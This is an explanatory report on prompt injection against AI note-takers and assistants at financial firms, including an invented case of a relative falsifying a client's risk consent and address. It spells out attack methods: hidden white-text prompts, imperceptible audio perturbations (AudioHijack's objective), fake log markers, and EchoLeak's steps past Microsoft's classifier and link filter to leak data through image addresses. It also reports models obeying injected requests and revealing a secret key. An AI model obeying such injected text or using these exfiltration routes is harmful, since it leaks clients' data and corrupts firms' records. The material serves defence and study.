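# Prompt injection in AI assistants at financial firms: meeting notes, retrieval and agent tools

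## How an assistant at a financial firm comes to read instructions from outsiders

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a large language model's input so that the model departs from what its operator or user asked for. A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, listed more than a dozen products that researchers had shown to be vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

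Financial firms are exposed to prompt injection because their staff handle so much material from other people, such as client emails, account statements and conversations. Many firms now pass this material to an assistant, which is a product built on a language model that answers questions, summarises or drafts text for a user. An assistant becomes an agent when it can also use tools to take actions in several steps with little supervision. A tool is a function the model can call, such as searching files, sending an email or updating a client's record.

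### What firms have deployed

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, tracks how its members use generative AI. FINRA (2025) sorted the uses into fourteen types, including audio-to-text conversion, drafting, and the automation of workflows with agents. The most common, according to *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's annual oversight report published in December 2025, is "Summarization and Information Extraction", which means condensing large volumes of text and pulling key facts out of unstructured documents. FINRA based the ranking on a survey of firms and on contact with other regulators, and gave no percentages.

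For example, on 26 March 2026 Bank of America (2026) announced the full-scale rollout of its AI-Powered Meeting Journey at Merrill Wealth Management and Bank of America Private Bank. The product gathers what the bank knows about a client into preparation material. With the client's consent, it captures and summarizes the discussion in virtual meetings, then turns the notes into decisions, next steps, tasks and documentation. According to ThinkAdvisor, the bank said the product saves up to four hours per meeting, and one of the bank's executives explained that it works inside the CRM, the database of client details, notes and tasks.

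AMP, an Australian wealth manager, has used two products. iTnews' *AMP gets advisers to document client meetings with Copilot* described how its advisers recorded, transcribed and summarised client meetings with one of them, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Nick Hilton, AMP's general manager for advice delivery, said at a Microsoft event that an adviser might hold eight to ten one-hour meetings a week and spend 45 minutes writing up each. With Copilot, the summary was ready 10 to 15 minutes after the meeting ended. He put the saving at eight hours a week, although even ten write-ups at 45 minutes each would take only 7.5 hours. AMP told advisers not to use the tools to produce calculations, modelling or advice documents.

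The Copilot story partly concerns advisers aligned with AMP, and the arrangement it describes has probably changed. In December 2024 AMP completed the sale of its advice licensees to Entireti, keeping a 30% stake, according to AMP's *ASX Release* (2024). AMP's own product for advisers is now AI FileNote, a feature of its North investment platform. It turns a recording of a client review into a full transcript and a structured file note, which the adviser can edit, according to Maloney's *North unveils innovative AI FileNote assistant for advisers* (2025). AMP estimates in *North delivers market-first portal for adviser efficiency and client engagement* (2026) that advisers save up to seven days a year with it, assuming 100 client reviews a year and 30 minutes saved on each.

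Other firms have done the same. In Britain, Quilter has given all the advisers in its network a tool to record, transcribe and summarise client meetings (Purkess, 2026, *Quilter develops AI tool for advisers with tech specialist Aveni*). The Australian pension fund UniSuper chose note-taking for a team of 50 advisers as its first agent's job (iTnews, *UniSuper starts to explore agentic AI*). The time savings are all the companies' own claims, but asking who can put words in front of the model only requires that the products be in use.

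### One stream of text

When an adviser asks an assistant to summarise that morning's meeting, the model receives much more than that short request. The software around the model first assembles a context, which is all the text or audio the model gets for one task. The context normally opens with the system prompt, the firm's or vendor's standing instructions on the assistant's role and limits, which users typically cannot see. The adviser's request comes next, followed by whatever the software has fetched, such as the transcript, recent emails or old notes. Engineers call this fetching retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation.

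The system prompt, documents and any other text reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word-sized or smaller pieces in which models process text. The software usually adds markers to show which part is the system prompt and which is a document, but these markers are also tokens. The model has learned in training to give weight to them, and nothing outside the model checks that it does so on a given occasion.

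*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Egor Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the result with an email assistant simulated on a small Microsoft model. The system prompt told the model to summarise and send emails when the user asked, and never to act on requests it found inside an email. The user then asked for a summary of emails that included a friendly note from a colleague about a team-building event, which asked the recipient to confirm receipt. The model sent the confirmation, acting on an ordinary request between colleagues that was not meant as an attack.

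Engineers have solved a similar problem in older software, called SQL injection. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly written site passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the user's entry separately from the command, so that the database can never interpret the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models have no equivalent fix. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so developers cannot send it data separately from instructions. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection in the way that developers fixed SQL injection.

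Zverev and colleagues gave the missing separation a definition. Let *g* be a model that takes two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*, and let *x* be a short stray instruction, the probe. The separation score is

sep(*g*) = E [ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

where D measures how far apart two distributions of possible outputs lie, and E averages over many examples. In the first term the probe sits in the data, where a well-behaved model would merely process it. In the second it sits with the instructions, where the model ought to obey. A high score means that position matters. Now take a system that simply glues its two inputs together. Both terms become the same string, *s* + *x* + *d*, the outputs are identical and the score is exactly zero.

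Since nobody can compute that average directly, the researchers built a test set of 9,160 examples, each with a probe, which is a request whose answer should contain a telltale word. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the data ends with a request for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has treated the data as an instruction. Among the probes a model answers when they are placed in the instructions, the score is the share it ignores when they are placed in the data. No model they tested achieved high separation, and rewording the prompt or retraining the model either helped little or made it less useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the definition is still a clear statement of what a firm would want from its supplier.

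In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking in each part of the context. They found that models do distinguish between speakers, but infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from its label. Text in a web page that sounds like a user's request is therefore represented much as a real user's request would be. The degree of this confusion predicted, before the model had produced any output, whether an attack would succeed. If that holds generally, labelling a transcript as a transcript gives weak protection against a sentence in it that sounds like an adviser addressing the assistant.

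Researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into models. *ASIDE* (2025), for instance, proposes an architecture that rotates the numerical representation of every data token, so the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. This improved separation scores but does not guarantee separation. Vendors more commonly add a filter, a classifier or rule that tries to detect injected instructions or harmful outputs, and often sell it as a guardrail. David C warned against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword.

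### Direct and indirect injection, and what they are not

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the assistant's user and enters the instructions, as when a customer persuades a bank's public chatbot to ignore its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in material that the assistant processes for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

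The users of an adviser's assistant are the firm's own staff, so outsiders' instructions mostly have to reach it indirectly. This includes instructions from people who speak in a meeting. They may be talking live, and may even address the note-taker by name, but the firm is the user, and the model receives their words as material to summarise. Untrusted content is anything in the context that a person outside the firm's control could have written or said. The term implies no suspicion of the person. It covers an honest client's email and the friendly note about the team-building event.

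When an injection works, the model follows the injected instruction instead of the legitimate one, which is called an instruction override. The same injection will not work every time, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into something its maker forbids, such as giving a recipe for a weapon. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them. The remedies also differ, because training against jailbreaks teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and an injected instruction can be harmless in itself. In Zverev and colleagues' example, the email headed "Confirm"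 was harmless, and the problem was where the request to send it came from. A model that refused every harmful request would still have sent it.

FINRA defines a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. No one chooses the content of a hallucination, whereas someone who injects a falsehood can aim it at the one line of a file note that matters. The two may look identical, so an adviser who finds a wrong figure in a summary would have to check the transcript to see whether anyone had told the assistant to include it.

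Prompt injection unsettles existing security programmes mainly because they are built largely to keep unauthorised people out of a firm's systems. FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals* explains that prompt injection requires no break-in, because the attacker manipulates a system that already has legitimate access to the firm's data into misusing that access. The attacker steals no password, and the assistant opens only files it has permission to open. Security engineers have an older name for this pattern, the confused deputy: a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that firms should plan for the confusion.

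The damage from a prompt injection depends heavily on what the assistant can reach. FINRA notes that large firms tend to connect these systems to customer databases and trading systems, while small firms typically buy a vendor's product and depend on the vendor's controls. Least privilege, an old computer security principle, applies here with little change: an assistant should have only the data and tools its current task needs.

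### The path of an adviser meeting

An adviser might hold a review meeting by video with a married couple and their accountant. In this example, the assistant has the functions that Bank of America and AMP describe.

The assistant takes in text written by outsiders before the meeting starts. To prepare the adviser, it retrieves recent activity and earlier notes, and if the firm has connected it to the mailbox, it also retrieves the couple's emails and attachments. Some of those documents will come from third parties whom neither the adviser nor the couple has met.

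The meeting adds an hour of speech, much of it from the clients, which speech recognition turns into a transcript. The adviser's sentences and the accountant's appear in the same file in the same form, distinguished at most by a speaker's name that is also part of the text.

Next the model receives the transcript and the firm's template for a file note, and writes the summary. This step poses a difficulty peculiar to meetings, because clients often give the adviser instructions. They ask the adviser to send a form, to move money into cash, or to leave the children out of it for now, and a good note-taker turns these requests into action items. A vendor cannot tell the model to disregard every instruction in the transcript, because the product would be useless. The model has to use wording alone to distinguish requests to the adviser, which it should record, from requests to itself, which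 it should not carry out.

The summary then goes into the client record, so what the accountant said on a call becomes an entry in the firm's own database. Colleagues who were not in the meeting will take it as the firm's account of what happened. Unless the software keeps a provenance label, a marker of who supplied each piece of content, nothing in the entry shows which phrases came from an outsider. The entry may also stay there for a long time. Inez Louzonis, who heads platforms and capabilities at Merrill, told ThinkAdvisor's reporter and others that the new product can, for example, bring up a note from five years ago that the adviser had forgotten. It would bring up an injected sentence just as readily, and that sentence would look like the firm's own writing.

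Finally, the assistant drafts a follow-up email and a list of tasks. The email contains text derived from the transcript and goes outside the firm under the adviser's name. The couple's reply arrives in the mailbox, where the assistant may retrieve it during the next round of preparation.

An adviser can stop this at the summary, because AMP's file note is editable. Someone who attended the meeting will probably notice a decision that nobody made, but a missing caveat is harder to spot. Checking the note line by line against the recording would also reduce the advertised savings from writing less, which are the reason for buying the product.

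### What an attacker needs

According to Willison's 2025 essay, an assistant puts data at risk of theft when it combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used for exfiltration. Exfiltration means moving data out of the firm to a place an attacker can read. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the model to collect the private data and send it out.

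Firms most easily overlook the outward channel, the route by which stolen data leaves. Email is the obvious route, but Willison points out that stolen text can also leave in the web address of an image that is loaded or a link that the user clicks. A mailbox tool can supply every part of the attack by itself, because its messages are private, anyone can write to the address, and the tool can send email.

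In the couple's meeting, the client record supplies the private data and the conversation supplies the untrusted content. Whether an attacker can get the data out depends on the product. If the assistant only drafts the follow-up email, the attacker has to get the stolen data past the adviser who reads it before sending, but there is no such check if the assistant sends the email on its own. Bank of America describes its meeting summary as shareable, but did not specify in its announcement what approval is needed before it is shared.

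An attacker might also want to falsify a summary rather than steal data, which requires only that the assistant be exposed to untrusted content. For example, a note-taker might receive one transcript and return one page, with no access to the client record, a mailbox or the internet. Someone who speaks in the meeting can still try to make it record that the adviser explained a fee, or leave out that the client objected to a risky fund. Willison found that when researchers reported data-stealing injections, vendors usually responded by closing the channel through which the data escaped. That fix would not make this note-taker any harder to mislead.

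## A meeting participant who gives the note-taker instructions

In this invented example, Joan Dunn, a 78-year-old widow, has her yearly review with her financial adviser by video. Her nephew Colin joins from his own laptop in case she has trouble with the technology. Everyone has agreed to let the firm's note-taker record the call. Afterwards, the note-taker will write a summary, list action items and draft a follow-up email.

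Early on, Mrs Dunn says she would lose sleep if her savings fell by much. Half an hour later, while the adviser is looking for a document and only half listening, Colin says that, "for the notes", his aunt now accepts high risk and wants her statements sent to a new address, which he reads out. "Well, we'll see," says Mrs Dunn. The adviser goes on to her tax return.

### From the call to the client record

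Speech recognition turns Colin's sentence into text, probably without mistakes. The transcript labels the line with his name because he joined from his own laptop. If he had been sharing his aunt's, it might well have used her name. The transcript keeps her "we'll see" but loses the doubtful tone. A passing remark is now part of a written record, though the harm so far is slight, since anyone who reads the whole transcript can see who spoke and what Mrs Dunn said earlier. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* contrasts human minutes, which somebody curates, with AI transcripts, which preserve jokes, offhand remarks and statements that the speaker corrected a moment later.

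The summary does more damage. *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of how well models understand meetings, includes the prompts it used with models from OpenAI and Google. The summary prompt states that the model is generating a meeting summary, then supplies optional context and the transcript. A companion prompt reads "Extract all action items mentioned in the meeting." Commercial note-takers presumably use longer prompts, but Colin's new address fits this description because he mentioned it in the meeting. So the summary lists "Client accepts high risk" as a decision and "Update postal address" as an action. The model has shortened "Colin says she accepts" to "she accepts" and dropped the remark about losing sleep, which leaves the firm with a false record of consent.

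The adviser skims the summary and approves it, and both items go into the client record. A colleague might recommend an unsuitable fund because of the risk entry, and the losses might then go unnoticed because the statements now go to an address Colin chose. If Mrs Dunn complains in two years, the firm will look up what she said and find this note, which it may be legally required to keep. An agent with permission to edit the record could make both changes before anyone had read the summary.

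The follow-up email thanks Mrs Dunn for her time and confirms her new risk level and address, so the firm has told its client something false in writing. The email is also the best chance of catching the mistake, provided she reads it closely. If Colin looks after her email, or the adviser copies him in out of courtesy, probably nobody will object, and the lack of a reply will look like agreement.

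Colin needed no technical skill for this, and he never addressed the note-taker. He may even be honest, and his aunt may have told him over lunch that she wanted more growth and was moving in with her daughter. Even then, the firm's note would be just as poorly supported, because it would present his account as her decision.

### A statement, a cue and a command

People who speak with the notes in mind may be doing quite different things, and a firm needs to treat them differently.

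| Act | In Mrs Dunn's meeting | What a good note-taker would do |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine statement for the record | Mrs Dunn asks the adviser to note that she has moved house | Record it as her statement |
| Cue phrasing | Colin calls high risk "the key decision" and repeats it before the call ends | Record it under his name, with no extra weight for the wording |
| Command to the model | Colin tells the note-taker to leave out his aunt's worry about losses | Keep the worry in, and alert the adviser to the request |

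Security specialists Evron and Schneier (2025) call cue phrasing "AI summarization optimization" in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*. They compare it to search-engine optimisation, in which a website's owner writes for both human readers and Google's software. A participant who wants a point in the summary keeps it short, repeats it, and makes it early in the meeting or when the topic changes. Contrasts of the form "this, not that" also help. So do phrases like "key takeaway", because many products organise their summaries under fixed headings, and speech that echoes a heading is more likely to appear under it.

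Evron and Schneier cite research finding that models give too much weight to sentences that already sound like a summary, to the openings of news articles, and to the start and end of transcripts. They describe some of this research as early, and none of the research they cite tested someone trying to manipulate a note-taker in a live meeting. The effect is plausible, but nobody seems to know how large it is in current note-takers.

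Cue phrasing isn't prompt injection in the strict sense. Colin has placed no instruction in the context, so a filter that looks for instructions will find nothing. The model is picking out what seemed important, as the firm asked. People do have reasons to try to influence an assistant. Microsoft (2026) identified more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that could bias the recommendations of AI assistants. If businesses will do this to win customers, a relative who hopes to inherit might try something similar.

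A command to the model is prompt injection, and crude commands often fail. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, gives an example in which a model had to summarise meeting notes containing a paragraph with instructions to drop its rules and reveal its system prompt. The model declined and offered a summary of the meeting. In another example, a model had to translate some text and keep a key secret. The text included a request for the key, along with the attacker's claim that this request was the controlling one. The model gave up the key. Two examples can't show how often such attacks succeed, but they suggest that a failed crude attempt is poor evidence of safety. A command in Mrs Dunn's meeting would also look much milder than either of these. An adviser might well ask for a remark to be left out of a file note, and Ye and colleagues found that models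 infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds.

Clients may legitimately do all of these things, which makes it hard to draw boundaries. Mrs Dunn might ask for her sister's illness to stay out of the notes, and most advisers would want to respect that. Her request is worded like Colin's request to leave out her worry about losses. It differs because the illness is a private family matter and omitting it harms nobody, but a model can't reliably work that out from the transcript. It also can't tell whether Colin holds a power of attorney, which would let him speak for his aunt on money, because the proof would be in a separate file. Even cue phrasing is good practice when advisers use it to restate each decision clearly at the end of a meeting, since this helps the client as well as the note-taker.

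A vendor could avoid some of this difficulty by never letting anything said in the meeting change how the note-taker works. The summary would report that Colin asked to omit something, and the adviser would decide whether to omit it. This is awkward for Mrs Dunn, because a note saying she asked to keep her sister's illness private would reveal the illness. It also relies on the model to recognise a command and not follow it, which models do unreliably. It would not prevent cue phrasing or false statements from affecting the summary.

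### Chat, display names and files

Colin spoke his instructions aloud, so his aunt and the adviser could both hear them. People are less likely to notice instructions typed in the meeting chat, particularly while someone is sharing a screen. Chat text also needs no speech recognition, so it arrives exactly as written. However, some products may summarise only the audio, in which case the model would not receive the chat.

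Display names are a less obvious route. Meeting software commonly lets guests choose their own, and the transcript may repeat that name before every line they speak. A guest who joins as "Joan Dunn" has therefore written the label that the firm relies on to tell its client from everyone else. The name could in principle also contain an instruction, though it would have to be short and everyone in the meeting could see it. There seem to be no published tests of attacks through chat or display names on a meeting product, so the concern about both rests on how the software assembles the context.

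Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) describes a demonstration of the document route by the security researcher Michael Bargury. The attacker first shares a document to the victim's Google Drive. The document looks like a company policy on meetings, but it contains a 300-word prompt in white text at font size one. A person is unlikely to notice the prompt, but a model reads it like any other text. In Bargury's video, the victim asks ChatGPT to summarise their last meeting with "Sam". The hidden prompt says there has been a mistake and no summary is necessary. It claims that the user is a developer in a hurry who needs the model to search the Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to other programs. It instructs the model to put the keys in the web address of an image, one of the outward channels that Willison described.

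The Decoder reported that the attack by Bargury's company, Zenity, needed no user interaction. This is true of planting the file, because the attacker only had to share it with the victim. The victim still had to make a request that led ChatGPT to the file, but the request was an ordinary one, for a meeting summary. ChatGPT could search the victim's Drive through Connectors, a feature that links it to services such as Gmail and Microsoft 365.

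In Mrs Dunn's case, Colin wouldn't need to attend. He could email the adviser a household budget a week earlier, and the assistant might retrieve it while preparing for the meeting or writing it up. A file can hold far more text than anyone could say on a call without seeming odd, and the text can be hidden. Least privilege helps here, because a note-taker that receives only the audio can't be attacked this way.

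### Instructions that people cannot hear

An attacker can hide an instruction in speech if the model takes in sound directly. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) demonstrates this with a method called AudioHijack. AudioHijack targets large audio-language models, which accept audio and text together and answer in text or speech. The attacker controls only the audio, such as a recording that someone else will upload, and doesn't know what the user will ask.

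AudioHijack adds no spoken words. Instead, it alters an ordinary clip slightly, so that the model's own reply contains a sentence that the attacker chose in advance. The model may then carry on as if the user had asked for it. To find the alteration, the attacker's software adjusts the clip again and again to reduce the quantity

*L* = *L*(target) + α · *L*(echo) + β · *L*(attention).

*L*(target) is large when the model is unlikely to give the chosen reply. It averages over many possible user requests so that the clip will work whatever the user asks. *L*(echo) measures how far the altered clip is from the same clip with natural room echo. Keeping this distance small helps stop the change from sounding like interference. *L*(attention) equals max(κ − *W*, 0), where *W* is the average attention weight on the audio while the model writes its reply and κ is a minimum set by the attacker. This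 term penalises any clip for which *W* falls below κ. The constants α and β set the balance between the three terms.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models that anyone can download, usually with 15-second clips, and tried each clip against 100 user requests that had not been used to make it. The target behaviours included claiming that the audio was empty, refusing to help, giving false information, passing on a phishing link and misusing tools. On the three models that could use tools, average success was 96% for an unauthorised web search and 79% for reading the user's calendar and emailing it to the attacker. For the behaviours that needed no tools, the averages were between 84% and 94%. SpeechGPT was the only model that resisted the attacks fairly well, with success rates of 15% to 42%.

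A client review lasts much longer than 15 seconds, so a smaller test on recordings of company earnings calls is more informative. The researchers altered 15 seconds of each recording to try to make the smallest model respond that it could hear nothing. This worked 97% of the time on one-minute recordings but only 58% of the time on ten-minute ones. Altering 30 seconds raised the ten-minute success rate to 89%. Their hardware could not handle longer recordings, so nobody knows how well the attack would work on an hour of conversation.

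An attacker needs the model's internal parameters to make a clip. These are public for open models, and some commercial products are closely related to open models. Chen and colleagues took clips that had succeeded on their own machines and sent them to voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. The clips succeeded 52% to 98% of the time, depending on the target behaviour, when the agent ran a version of the same model. They succeeded 14% to 65% of the time against a larger Mistral model that shared only the component that processes sound. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft responded that developers can add safeguards in the application around the model, and Mistral did not reply.

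In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked AI agents without using the models' parameters. They disguised spoken instructions as noise, sped them up or translated them into another language, then overlaid them on a user's voice. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the 11 agents they tested, followed the instructions in 69.10% of attempts on average. The agents ran in a sandbox with simulated tools, and the researchers caution that a real product might not carry out the same actions.

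Chen and colleagues also tried several defences, mostly with poor results. Adding examples of injection to the model's prompt as a warning lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most behaviours. When they asked the model to check its own reply, it caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. It almost never caught replies that falsely claimed to hear nothing, since "I'm unable to hear the audio" is an ordinary thing for an assistant to write. The best detector examined the model's attention weights, which the attack manipulates, and caught 93% of attacks. An attacker who knew about this detector could use a lower κ, which cut detection to 69% and lowered attack success by at most ten points. A firm that buys its note-taker can't run this check because it has no access to the model's internals.

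The researchers identify online meetings as a likely setting because each participant supplies their own audio, but they didn't test any meeting product. Video calls compress sound and remove noise, which might destroy the alteration, though one result hints that it could survive. Distortions such as resampling and filtering did little to help tell altered clips from clean ones, and the researchers think this is because they don't remove the alteration.

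### Note-takers that transcribe first

AudioHijack depends on a single model that processes the audio and writes the answer. Many note-takers instead use a speech recogniser to produce a transcript and a language model to summarise it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on a different attack against speech models, describes this arrangement as still widely adopted, even though transcription discards acoustic information. That loss helps protect against AudioHijack, because an alteration that steers a language model through sound can't steer one that receives only text. The attacker would have to make the speech recogniser write the chosen sentence into the transcript.

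Researchers have tried for years to fool speech recognisers, with mixed results. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports four attacks on Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, made without access to its parameters. None changed the share of wrong words by more than about 1.5 percentage points compared with clean speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) had more success with a different technique. Speech altered to fool one version of Whisper also caused substantial errors in other versions and in recognisers of a different design, while human listeners got only 5.47% of the words wrong. Both papers measure errors, though, and causing wrong words is much easier than making a recogniser produce a particular sentence. Older attacks that aimed for a particular sentence generally needed access to the recogniser's parameters.

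Deleting speech may be easier. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong (2025) studied attacks in which a short prepared sound makes Whisper end its transcript early, so later speech never reaches the summary. An adviser might not notice a missing minute, though they would surely notice an empty transcript.

So AudioHijack as published should not work against a note-taker that transcribes first, because inaudible changes to the audio are more likely to garble or remove words than to insert a command. But Colin can still say what he wants aloud, and a better recogniser will pass his words to the model more faithfully. Vendors may also move to models that process audio directly, because tone of voice is useful in a summary. A firm should therefore ask its vendor whether the note-taker transcribes first or processes audio directly, and require notice if that changes.

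### The experiment nobody seems to have published

No published study appears to have measured how often a participant can override the summary of a real meeting. The concern is based on the mechanism, in which instructions and transcript reach the model as a single stream of text, and on experiments with similar systems.

The most informative of these concerns computer security. Security teams use language models to summarise logs, the records that computers keep of their own activity, and an attacker can often get text of their choosing into a log. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes one attack that added a fake end-of-log marker, followed by a reassuring verdict. In 96% of summaries produced with only naive defences, the model left out the intrusion, described it in softer terms or concluded that nobody needed to act. None of the summaries contained the explicit label "benign",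 so a monitoring program that searched for false labels would have missed nearly every successful attack. Constraining the model's outputs reduced the share of distorted summaries only to 38%, because the model could still pick a reassuring template.

The equivalent for Mrs Dunn would be a summary in which every sentence is true but her fear of losses appears as "discussed attitude to risk". The comparison is limited because the log attack used punctuation that imitates the software's own markers. This punctuation is hard to say aloud, and a speech recogniser would probably write it out as words. The attack fits chat messages and files better, because they preserve punctuation.

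Permiso, a security company, tested Microsoft's Copilot, which many advisers already have. It found that text in an incoming email could shape the summary Copilot wrote, and that Copilot behaved differently in Outlook's summarise button, in Outlook's side panel and in Teams, so a firm can't assume that a summary feature it has tested in one place will behave the same way in another.

### Defences for the summary

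Speaker labels would have helped most with Colin's remark. If the summary had read "Colin said that Mrs Dunn accepts high risk", the adviser would probably have questioned it. Evron and Schneier suggest going further by tagging each input with its source and weighting it by the speaker's role. A firm could, for example, require the client's own words for any change of risk level or address. Enforcing that rule in ordinary software would be safer than including it in the model's instructions.

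But a label works only if the software identifies the speaker correctly. It fails when two people share a laptop, a guest picks a misleading name, or the software attributes a line to the wrong person. Checking the voice itself is hard in a meeting. Liu and colleagues built a defence that separates overlapping voices and tests whether an instruction comes from a consistent speaker. It detected attacks with up to 96% accuracy, but gave more false alarms when many people were talking. Liu and colleagues also assumed that only the user's voice should be trusted. In a client review, the adviser, the client and perhaps an accountant all have good reason to speak, and the software must account for what each of them may decide.

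Linking each line of the summary to the relevant moment in the recording lets the adviser check it quickly. The adviser clicks on "Client accepts high risk" and hears Colin. This works well for catching invented decisions and wrong attributions, as long as the adviser clicks. It can't help with Mrs Dunn's remark about losing sleep, because the summary omits the remark and so has no link to it.

Discounting cue phrases looks riskier. Evron and Schneier relay advice from CloudSEK, a security company, to strip out suspicious text, detect excessive repetition and give repeated content less weight. They add that a summariser could discount phrases like "key takeaway" and favour consensus over fervour. But clients often repeat something because it matters to them. If Mrs Dunn had mentioned her fear of losses four times, a summariser that discounts repetition might have trimmed the most important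 thing she said. Favouring consensus would also disadvantage a client whose relatives all disagree with her. It seems better to show the adviser that a point came up repeatedly, and who raised it, than to adjust its weight without telling the adviser.

All of these measures rely on the adviser's review. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated minutes in car engineering, points out that even when software summarises a meeting as it happens, the person who convened it can revise the minutes only afterwards. By then the adviser may have held two more meetings. Omissions are harder to spot than false lines because the adviser has to recall the missing remark while reading a page that appears complete. Permiso warns that users tend to treat an assistant's output as system-generated even when an attacker has shaped it, so they are even less likely to look for gaps.

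Firms can make omissions easier to catch by having the adviser write down the client's main worries in a line or two before opening the summary, then compare the two. The template could also include a compulsory field for doubts and objections, with links to the client's own words, so that an empty field prompts a check. A second model that searches the transcript for objections the summary left out might also help, but it would read the same untrusted content as the first.

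The strongest check on a change of address or risk level is for someone at the firm to phone Mrs Dunn and ask her. This works whether Colin was honest, chose his phrases carefully or gave the model a command, and it doesn't depend on the summary or on how the note-taker handles sound. The firm should call the number it held before the meeting, in case Colin also supplied a new phone number.

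## An email that makes a workplace assistant leak files: Microsoft 365 Copilot

A stranger can reach an adviser's assistant by email if the assistant searches the mailbox, whereas Colin had to join the call or at least know his aunt's adviser well enough to send a budget. Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly shown that such emails could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that AMP's advisers used for their meeting notes, leak private data. In the best-known case, EchoLeak, the victim did not have to open the email.

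### What Copilot reads before it answers

Copilot searches the firm's data in a retrieval step that Microsoft calls grounding. The search runs through Microsoft Graph, which links a company's emails, Teams chats and documents, including files in shared SharePoint sites and personal OneDrive storage. Microsoft says the search looks for similar meanings as well as matching words, so a question about fees might bring up an email that mentions only "charges".

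Copilot searches only what the signed-in user has permission to open, so an adviser can't use it to read the payroll. The attacks described here didn't depend on this check failing. The danger is that the check doesn't consider who wrote an item. An adviser has permission to open both an email from a stranger and the file on a client's house purchase. Copilot can place both in the same context, where words in the email can affect what the model does with the file. Copilot is then a confused deputy, using the adviser's access on the stranger's behalf.

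Aim Security, which found EchoLeak, called it an "LLM scope violation". *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) defines the term as instructions from an untrusted source making the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, blamed the mixing of trusted and untrusted data.

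### EchoLeak, component by component

Aim disclosed EchoLeak on 11 June 2025, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The attack got past several protections, each based on an assumption that probably looked reasonable when Microsoft's engineers made it.

The attack began with a text-only email, which could come from any address. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study drawn from public sources, assume that ordinary mail security would deliver it because it contained no malware. Mail filters largely protect people from attachments, links and forged senders, on the assumption that plain text is harmless until someone acts on it, which is no longer true when an assistant also reads the mailbox.

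The email then had to turn up in Copilot's search results. Microsoft hasn't published the details of its retrieval engine, but systems that search by meaning commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and do the same with the question. They then compare the question *q* with each passage *p* using the cosine similarity

sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖),

which is close to 1 when the two have similar meanings. The passages with the highest scores go into the context. A short email on one subject scores well for only a few questions. The software may split a long email into passages *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the email gets in if any of them scores well. Its best score, the maximum of sim(*q*, *p*ᵢ), can only rise as the sender adds passages on other subjects. Aim wrote a long email on this principle, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.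 The failed assumption was that a relevant passage is also a fit source, since the search ranked an outsider's text alongside the company's own.

Goldman says Copilot scans emails in the background, but in Ravia's account the email did nothing until Copilot retrieved it to answer a question. "Zero-click" therefore means that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they still had to use Copilot, which people who have it presumably do most days.

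Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim got past it by addressing the instructions to the employee who received the email, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Business emails are full of requests, so the injection did not stand out from ordinary correspondence as the classifier's designers had assumed it would. Ravia adds that good training examples of real injections are scarce, which is a problem for filters in general.

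The attacker also needed a way to get the data out. Copilot couldn't send an email by itself here, although newer agents such as Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can take actions. That left web addresses, the outward channel that Willison described, since whoever runs a website can log the full address that each visitor requests. Microsoft had foreseen this and made Copilot remove links to outside websites from its answers. But links can be written in more than one notation, and the removal software missed some that the display software still turned into working links. Microsoft had assumed that both programs would treat the same text as links.

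With a link, the victim still had to click. Aim removed that step by having Copilot include an image in its answer, because browsers fetch images automatically. Displaying the answer therefore sent a request with the stolen data in the image's address.

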